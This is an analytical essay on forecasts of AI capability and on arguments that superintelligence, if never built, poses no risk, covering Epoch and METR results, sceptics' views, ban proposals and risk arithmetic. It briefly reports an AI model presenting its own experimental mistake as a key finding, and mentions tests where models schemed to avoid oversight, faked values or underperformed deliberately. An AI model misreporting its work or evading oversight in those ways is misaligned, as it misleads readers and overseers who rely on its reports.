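Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers score each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to an employee's, and only a score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

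Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A human researcher could also set the limit too low, but misreporting the failures is more worrying because it would mislead a reader who trusted the summary.

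*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

The test is small and covers one unusual employer. It is also biased towards showing failure, because Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. How quickly tasks leave the list is therefore a better measure of progress than AI's failures on the tasks that remain.

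METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year ago were clearly below it. One likely reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, needs quick checks, and nobody can tell within minutes whether a new research direction was a wise choice.

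The technology writer Ramez Naam criticises the time-horizon trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI's success at their own employees' tasks. He uses horizons for 80 per cent success, and for models METR hasn't tested, he estimates its horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His ratios for the best models in September imply in-house horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

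OpenAI's agents can handle longer tasks when the required reliability is lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, they complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So at OpenAI, raising the required reliability from roughly even odds to 80 per cent shortens the tasks the agents can handle from a few hours to about twelve minutes, a far steeper drop than in the worked example above. Length must be a poor guide to difficulty in ordinary work, where a ten-minute job can depend on something that only one colleague knows.

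Two things could exaggerate Naam's gap. An employee who knows the code may finish in two hours what takes METR's contractors a day, so the same agent would have a shorter horizon if tasks were timed by how long employees take. Some in-house tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 per cent are, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. These effects probably don't explain a factor of 33, and they do even less to explain why the gap is growing. Naam is right that anyone who reads "a working week" as a week of a researcher's job is badly overestimating today's AI. His evidence on growth is weaker, because it covers about four months at one company.

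### Missed dates on both sides

Early forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In March 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the following year. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast is still open.

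These failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust a confident date, but they are much weaker evidence that superintelligence is far away. People would have made the same bad guesses in 1965 whether the true date was 2029 or 2229. Simon also had no series of measurements to extrapolate from.

Forecasts that AI would progress slowly have also been wrong. Williams recounts that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring well enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. One such surprise proves little, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen. But the tournament's AI specialists also thought it unlikely, giving it an 8.6 per cent chance. Williams contrasts these forecasters with Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story of AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

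Cotra made a more precise forecast on 14 January 2026. She predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave it a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and by November the longest time horizon was about 40 hours. This was the second time she had guessed too low, although she is among the people most inclined to expect fast progress.

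Some forecasts still overestimate AI progress. Naam calculates that the original "AI 2027" scenario implied horizons more than a hundred times as long as the ones OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. People have therefore tended to underestimate how fast AI would pass tests and overestimate how fast passing tests would lead to doing jobs. Companies made the same mistake with self-driving cars, which they promised for about 2020 and did not deliver on time. One of Newport's readers cites these cars as a warning against AI forecasts, but Newport now counts cars that drive through crowded city streets among the most impressive AI systems.

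### Money and electricity

Developers have made models better partly by spending more on each one, and that can't go on for long. If a laboratory spent $1 billion on a training run and tripled the amount every year, it would be spending $243 billion after five years and more than $2 trillion after seven. Using the models also costs money. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers' coding agents use $23,000 of computing in a day.

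Electricity is a nearer limit. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their consumption by 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. It also found that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support, so developers won't build all of them.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, examines how such limits affect forecasts. If superintelligence needs only a few more years of rapid growth in computing power, it will come soon. If it needs more, progress will slow around 2030, when the next increase in computing power would cost trillions, and the remaining improvements could take many years. Compared with a forecast based on a steady trend, someone who accepts these limits should therefore put less probability on the 2030s relative to the years just before, and more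 on much later dates.

The same analysis predicted an earlier slowdown. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training, so laboratories could expand it far faster than they could buy chips. Once it took up a large share of the chips, they would no longer be able to do this, and the doubling time would return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet, at least on tasks that a computer can check, but the predicted period has another year to run.

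### The missing inventions

Newport expects the trends to fail for a different reason. In September 2026 he wrote that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he compared people who worry about it to a scientist who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone will clone one.

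If language models lack an essential ingredient, they should get stuck on tasks that need it, however large they become. This is hard to test because Newport doesn't name the ingredients, but two claims in his earlier essay can be checked. He wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. About a year later, models complete well-specified software tasks that take a specialist a week. He also wrote that nobody knew how to make AI powerful enough to build whole new, cutting-edge computer systems on its own. That still looks roughly right, since OpenAI's agents fail at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running its models efficiently.

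ARC-AGI-3 was a fairer test of the idea because its designers were looking for a missing ability. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the aim by trying things, which makes it difficult to pass by remembering text. The leading models scored no more than 2 per cent early in 2026, as a reader of Newport's September essay points out. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Because players must work out the games for themselves, the test fits poorly with another reader's reply that benchmarks are only knowledge checks.

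Newport could answer that somebody supplied one of the inventions. The AI newsletter Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", which usually means that a model passes its work through some of its layers more than once. If that counts as an invention, Newport was right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but the gap closed within months. If it doesn't count, models learned to work out unfamiliar games without one. Either way, the wait could be short even if inventions are missing, because thousands of well-paid people are looking for them. To argue that the wait will be long, Newport would have to say what is missing and why it will be hard to find.

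Good judgment on open-ended work is one plausible candidate, given the results from Epoch and METR. Another is the ability to keep learning on the job, as an employee does over several years. A safety researcher who commented on the earlier essay agrees with Newport that language models won't lead to superintelligence, but still puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about even. He points out that twenty years is long enough for researchers to invent and develop several new kinds of AI.

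### Doubting the speed but not the direction

Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". He considers it responsible because it acknowledges how fast AI has improved. A responsible sceptic doubts only the speed and scale of the change that enthusiasts expect, and doesn't call today's systems fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that they plainly have, or announce that progress is about to stall.

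His first argument is that the enthusiasts need very strong evidence, because they predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, and predictions like that are nearly always wrong. This argument has some force against a particular year. It has less against AI progress in general, because the superforecasters who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3 per cent chance were probably applying much the same rule. A presumption against dramatic change should count for less in a field where several dramatic changes have already happened.

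Sceptics who dispute the speed of progress but not its direction should still expect AI to reach a given level of ability, only later. If the true doubling time for useful work is a year instead of 3.6 months, AI would take more than three times as long to get there. Williams also argues that, because there is no decisive sceptical argument, the enthusiasts might be right, and societies should give that possibility heavy weight when deciding what to do.

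### Current forecasts

Several prominent forecasts from late 2026 are for AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. On 25 November Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder who helped to devise the measure of universal intelligence, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. His forecast has been unusually stable, as he had already settled on a central date of about 2028 by 2011. His co-founder Demis Hassabis was reported in October to expect AGI within two to three years and to be moving his estimate earlier. Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI, and has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

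OpenAI aims to reach a narrower goal, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research "intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The in-house results in OpenAI's November follow-up, which Udinmwen and Naam discuss, make the intern look less impressive. It finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so it needs a good deal of direction.

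All these people work for companies that gain from the belief that AGI is near. Surveys reach people with less at stake, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same world, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey is also three years old, and the previous one, a year earlier, had put the date for every task at 2060.

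The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible rather than choosing a date. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could continue at about the recent rate. Or it could accelerate sharply, for example if AI speeds up AI research, as METR found it already does at Anthropic. On tasks that a computer can check, progress since the report came out in February has looked like the second or third path. On open-ended work, there isn't yet a long enough series of measurements to tell.

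### Evidence to watch for by the end of 2028

The next table shows the horizon after two years for different doubling times. It uses two starting points, a METR horizon of 40 hours and the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply for OpenAI's own work.

| Doubling time | METR's tasks, 50 per cent success | OpenAI's own work, 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About two working years | 20 hours |
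| 7 months | About 11 working weeks | 2.2 hours |
| 12 months | 4 working weeks | 48 minutes |

The right-hand column matters more because both sides already agree that AI does well on well-defined tasks. If OpenAI's agents still can't reliably do an hour of ordinary work by the company's staff at the end of 2028, people who expect superintelligence within a few years will have been extending the wrong trend. It would also count against them if human researchers were still choosing the experiments and catching the agents' mistakes after March 2028, or if Epoch's staff were still rejecting most of the same kinds of work.

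Sceptics about speed should change their minds if AI agents can reliably do several days of ordinary work, or if Epoch hands most of its present tasks to them, including research planning. Newport's view would be weakened most if language models achieved this through more training and computing power alone. Sceptics who expect none of this by 2028 can say so now and give a probability, as Cotra did.

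The results would show whether the fast progress on tests extends to the work needed to build superintelligence. Neither result would show that superintelligence had arrived or that it never will. Epoch's standard is a competent employee's performance, and a machine that meets it may still be far from greatly exceeding the best people.

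## From "never built" to "safe"

If no superintelligence ever exists, none will ever hurt anyone. This is true by logic alone, so no discovery about AI could disprove it. Logicians call it a vacuous truth, a statement about all members of a class that is true only because the class is empty. A man who owns no yachts can truthfully say that all his yachts are in the harbour, and also that all of them have sunk. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, "every superintelligence is harmless" and "every superintelligence kills everyone" are both vacuously true.

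People who worry about superintelligence are usually worried about conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds one. An airliner that is never built will never crash, but that doesn't show its design is safe. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, observes that people who call superintelligence impossible typically agree that it could be harmful if it existed, and that most of them give it a very small chance rather than none. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares AI researchers who deny that their field can succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

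A machine that doesn't exist can also do harm indirectly, if people believe in it. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention that the United States and China might similarly end up in a nuclear conflict over the race to build powerful AI systems, without either ever building one.

"Nobody will build it" can mean that nobody can, that nobody has yet, or that people will choose not to, and these give very different amounts of protection. Superintelligence might also never be built because something else destroys civilisation first. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons not to worry, cites a British poll in which 61 per cent of the people who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1 per cent gave this as a reason.

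### If nobody can build it

If a law of nature or a permanent limit on human ability rules out superintelligence, people are permanently safe from it without treaties or inspections, and safety researchers can work on less extreme problems. Cappelen and colleagues describe this case as a technical plateau. It is the only sense of "never built" in which protection lasts without any effort.

The protection is only as reliable as the case for impossibility, and the arguments from Gödel's theorem, complex systems and computational complexity don't establish that superintelligence is impossible. The obstacle would also have to be permanent. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and point out that doubts such as a shortage of training data may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. They add that AI might threaten humanity without being superintelligent,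 if millions of human-level systems controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Their technical plateau therefore has to rule out those systems too.

Some experts do expect a permanent obstacle. According to the *Taxonomy*, 22 per cent of 97 AI researchers in a 2022 poll said that even AGI would never happen, and another 34 per cent said it was more than 50 years away. A report by AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford University, said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, complains that the report gave no arguments or evidence for this, and writes that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity". Even if superintelligence is probably impossible, some risk remains.

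### If nobody has built it yet

The fact that nobody has built a superintelligence makes people safe from it today, but it gives no protection tomorrow. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi nevertheless argues from our present ignorance that there is nothing to worry about. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her argument from a video by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where both of them do research. It has four premises:

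1. The catastrophe in question requires AI that is smarter than people.
2. Those who expect such AI by 2030 are relying on recursive self-improvement.
3. Nobody can say exactly what operations a self-improving machine would have to carry out, because nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than people. Anyone who knew would have built one already.
4. The prediction is therefore pure speculation.

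Hattiangadi concludes that there is "no rational basis for concern" that AI will become smarter than people. She sets aside cases where people use machines to do harm or machines cause harm by accident, so she doesn't claim that AI in general is safe.

Häggström replies that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to any technology that doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows exactly how to build such a technology, or they would have built it, so by this argument nobody would ever have a reason to think about its effects. Economists who forecast growth would have no rational basis for their work, since most of the growth they predict comes from inventions that don't exist yet.

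His main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was "talking moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such a reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction or knew how to build a bomb. By Hattiangadi's standard the letter had no rational basis, but the first atomic bomb exploded six years later.

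One famous mistake doesn't show that experts are usually wrong to dismiss a technology. People remember Rutherford's dismissal because it turned out to be wrong, and forget the experts who correctly dismissed machines that never worked. But the example does refute the claim that worrying about a machine requires knowing how to build it. Szilard had partial evidence, because he had confirmed by experiment in March 1939 that splitting uranium releases neutrons. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace is similar but much weaker evidence, because nobody has an equation for intelligence as good as the physicists' equations for neutrons.

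Hattiangadi's third premise also requires more knowledge than AI developers need, since they rely on training to find operations that work. Her premise is easier to defend if it means only that nobody can justify great confidence in superintelligence by 2030. That is a good reason to doubt the date, but not to ignore the possibility.

Häggström's deeper worry is that we may not be able to learn to control superintelligence by trial and error. Inventors have usually learned from failures, even fatal ones, because other people survived to improve the design. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no second attempt, so it could be too late to start studying the dangers once the machine exists.

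#### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist then at the Chinese company Baidu who had earlier worked on AI at Google, gave a better reason for waiting. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs faster than earlier automation had.

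Russell answers that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He instead compares work on AI to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

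Superintelligence, unlike the asteroid, has no known arrival date, but this uncertainty favours starting earlier. Suppose that making superintelligence safe will take 20 years of research. If it is certainly 100 years away, people can wait 80 years before they begin. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is less than 20 years away, there is a 10 per cent chance that people will be unprepared even if they begin now, and delay can only raise it.

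Ng's point about productive work was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Researchers then had few systems that resembled the ones they feared. They can now experiment on language models, although nobody knows whether methods that work on these models will work on a superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues, in their reply to critics, mention tests in which models schemed to avoid oversight, pretended to accept new values or deliberately did badly to avoid scrutiny.

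The AI researcher Oren Etzioni made a related argument from a survey in which 67.5 per cent of the experts who replied expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He treated this as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", but in 2016 he and Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by the same logic people should ignore the worst risks of climate change. They also pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

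#### The atmosphere at Los Alamos

Engineers sometimes study a catastrophe before the machine that might cause it exists. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski begins a sceptical talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), with an example. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and release energy:

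$$^{14}\text{N} + {}^{14}\text{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\text{Mg} + \alpha + 17.7 \text{ MeV}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a helium nucleus, and 17.7 MeV is the energy released, millions of times what a typical chemical reaction releases per molecule. The danger was that each fusion would heat the surrounding air enough to cause more. The physicists calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it, judged the safety margin large enough, and went ahead.

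Nobody at Los Alamos argued that the bomb was safe because it didn't exist yet, and work continued even though somebody had imagined a disaster. Cegłowski says the physicists could be confident because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a superintelligence would do, so they can't calculate a margin of safety in the same way. This makes it harder to show either that a superintelligence would be dangerous or that it wouldn't be.

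### If people choose not to build it

A decision not to build superintelligence protects people as long as everyone who could build it sticks to the decision. If a worldwide ban had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues call a lasting ban a cultural plateau and consider several forms it might take. Governments could allow present AI and forbid anything more powerful, but the boundary would be unclear. Forbidding all machine learning, or even programming languages, would set a clearer boundary but would mean giving up an enormous amount of useful technology. For any ban to last, governments would have to agree that the danger is real, forgo the profits, and trust one another to comply.

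An accident might persuade them. Cappelen and colleagues note that small accidents are likely but easy to ignore, while accidents large enough to produce a ban are less likely and far worse. The accident would also have to be clearly caused by AI, and developers would have to be unable to prevent another like it with a minor change. The Hindenburg disaster helped to end passenger airships, but nuclear accidents had less effect on nuclear power. Russell notes that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Construction never stopped, though, and two new American reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

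The hardest problem is the race between developers. Suppose ten companies could each build a dangerous system. Building one gives a company a benefit it considers worth a 3-point rise in the risk of catastrophe, but adds 1 point to everyone's risk, including its own. Each company is therefore 2 points better off if it builds, whatever the others do. But if all ten build, each gets a benefit worth 3 points and faces 10 points of added risk, so all of them are worse off than if none had built. They could all recognise this and still go ahead, because no company can stop the others by holding back alone.

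#### Proposals for a ban

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, organised the statement. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts the number of signatories at more than 50,000.

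The institute also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The result would be more persuasive from a pollster with no stake. Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a request for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The prohibition would end once its two conditions were met, so someone could still build superintelligence even if the campaign succeeded completely.

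Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. The United States and China would lead a coalition and enforce these rules:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
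- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.
- Governments would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The restrictions on research are necessary because better methods achieve more with the same computation. If software efficiency tripled every year, in three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could accomplish what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today.

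Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover every country, and they acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Sanders and Casar's American bill to ban artificial superintelligence would face the same difficulty as the United States stopping alone, since it wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

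A ban that fails could also leave people worse off. Grossi (2025) worries in *What are the odds?* that an accident could frighten governments into cutting off funding for AI research, and that somebody would build a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. Human researchers would have stopped studying AI by then, so their methods for controlling it would be out of date. This is a reason to keep funding safety research during a ban, but it isn't a strong reason against banning dangerous training runs, because a ban on those runs can still allow safety research.

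#### Built but not released

Companies can also build a system and decide not to sell it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders expect to find a solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Mills reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so they are not superintelligences.

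If a later model did reach that level, it would count as built even if nobody outside the company could use it, because Bostrom's definition depends only on what a system can do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. According to Mills, unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's worst security incidents. An internal model may also be doing research on its successor.

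Keeping a model internal removes some dangers, since criminals can't simply buy access to it. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the claim that nobody has built superintelligence. Today anyone can test the leading public models and see their weaknesses. If companies kept their best models internal, a sceptic who judged AI by the public ones could sincerely keep saying that superintelligence was far away after somebody had built it.

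### Risk when nobody is certain

Few people are certain whether anyone will ever build superintelligence, so they need a way to combine the possibilities. The total risk of a catastrophe from AI is:

$$\text{total risk} = pq + (1 - p)s$$

- $p$ is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence.
- $q$ is the conditional risk, the chance of an AI catastrophe if somebody does.
- $s$ is the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody does, because of less capable systems.

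Suppose $p$ is 10 per cent and $q$ is 20 per cent. Then $pq$ is 2 per cent, or 1 in 50, even though superintelligence will probably never exist and would probably do no catastrophic harm if it did. If $s$ is half a per cent, the other term adds 0.45 per cent, and the total is 2.45 per cent.

If superintelligence is impossible, $p$ is zero and the total risk is $s$. Concluding from this that AI is safe requires assuming that $s$ is also close to zero, which no argument about superintelligence can show. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same assumption. It multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives by the chances of the later steps to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and counts every future without transformative AI as benign, with "more of the same". It therefore assumes that less capable AI is harmless, though this may be a reasonable simplification in a study of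 extinction.

How small would $p$ have to be for someone to dismiss superintelligence? One possible standard is a risk below 1 in 10,000. American nuclear regulators use that figure as a goal for the chance, in any year, that a reactor's core is damaged, which is a far smaller disaster than the one at issue here. With $q$ at 20 per cent:

$$p < \frac{0.0001}{0.2} = 0.0005$$

So $p$ would have to be below 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. The table gives $pq$ for other values.

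| Chance that somebody builds it ($p$) | $q$ = 5% | $q$ = 20% | $q$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.0025% | 0.01% | 0.025% |

Nobody has measured $q$, but 20 per cent is not an extreme figure among people who work on AI. Scher and colleagues cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A sceptic can reject these estimates and use a lower $q$. If $q$ is 1 per cent, meeting the standard of 1 in 10,000 still requires a confident prediction, with $p$ below 1 per cent.

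Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of "if-then contingencies", and that the failure of any one of them would prevent the disaster. He is right that each added step makes the whole sequence less likely. But five steps that are each 80 per cent likely still have a 33 per cent chance of all happening, so we can't judge the risk from the number of steps without estimating how likely each one is.

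The chance that an argument contains a mistake also limits how small $p$ can reasonably be. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of a proof that superintelligence is impossible, and would give superintelligence a 10 per cent chance without that proof. The remaining 1 per cent of doubt leaves $p$ at 0.1 per cent, twice the threshold of 1 in 2,000. Such mistakes happen even in well-understood sciences. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the predicted energy because physicists had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel.

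### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues divide the question further by how humanity might survive. They add two stories to the technical and cultural plateaus, and in both somebody does build extremely powerful AI. In alignment, the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In oversight, some systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them. If all four stories fail, AI destroys humanity, which they define as extinction, near-extinction or the permanent loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

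They treat the stories as layers of protection and estimate each layer's chance of success assuming the earlier layers have failed. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives the chance of destruction. The next table shows their examples. The first two layers also determine $p$, here the chance that somebody builds extremely powerful AI, and the last two determine $q$.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | $p$ | $q$ | Destruction |
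|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

These figures are illustrative. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, even though their estimates for each layer differ by a factor of only nine. To get down to 1 in 10,000, the strong optimist has to be 99 per cent sure that nobody will build such AI and 99 per cent sure that people would survive it if someone did.

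Cappelen and colleagues consider that too confident, because every story has its own difficulties. A ban has to hold despite the race to build AI. Alignment has to hold despite competition for resources and the companies' wish for systems that serve them against their rivals. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, and small yearly risks accumulate just as they do for a ban. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5 per cent or so. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must be at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would otherwise work to put the total risk at 5 per cent or less.

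#### Objections to the figures

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that this method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. For instance, there might be many superhuman systems, none strong enough to overcome the others. People could then survive even if many of the systems had hostile goals and nobody oversaw them. The usual method, which adds up the ways AI could destroy humanity, gives only a lower bound, because it may leave some out. Dung proposes using both methods, and notes that if the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

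In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a better party. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason nobody had thought of. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why others miss parties, but nobody has ever seen a society live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

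Grossi shows how much the estimated risk depends on the assumptions. If every layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the risk is 6.25 per cent. But people may need trustworthy AI to oversee other AI, so a failure of alignment could also remove some of the methods of oversight. If it removes half of them, the risk rises to about 9.4 per cent. Unknown ways to survive would lower the risk. One extra layer with a 50 per cent chance of failing would halve the original figure to about 3.1 per cent, and four would cut it to 0.4 per cent. Nobody can know how many unknown layers to add, so Grossi doubts that anyone can give a meaningful figure or even a range.

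His criticism is a good reason not to quote 6.25 per cent as if someone had measured it. But it also counts against dismissing the risk, because if nobody can estimate $p$ and $q$, a sceptic can't show that $p$ is below 1 in 2,000.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some critics object that this sort of reasoning could justify policies against any imaginable disaster, as long as it is big enough. Yampolskiy's argument is open to this objection. He writes that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, seems to count against scepticism. But any probability above zero gives the same infinite result, so his argument would apply equally to a one-in-a-trillion chance that an angry god will punish people for building computers, and to a one-in-a-trillion chance that the god will punish them for not building computers. It would therefore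 support contradictory policies.

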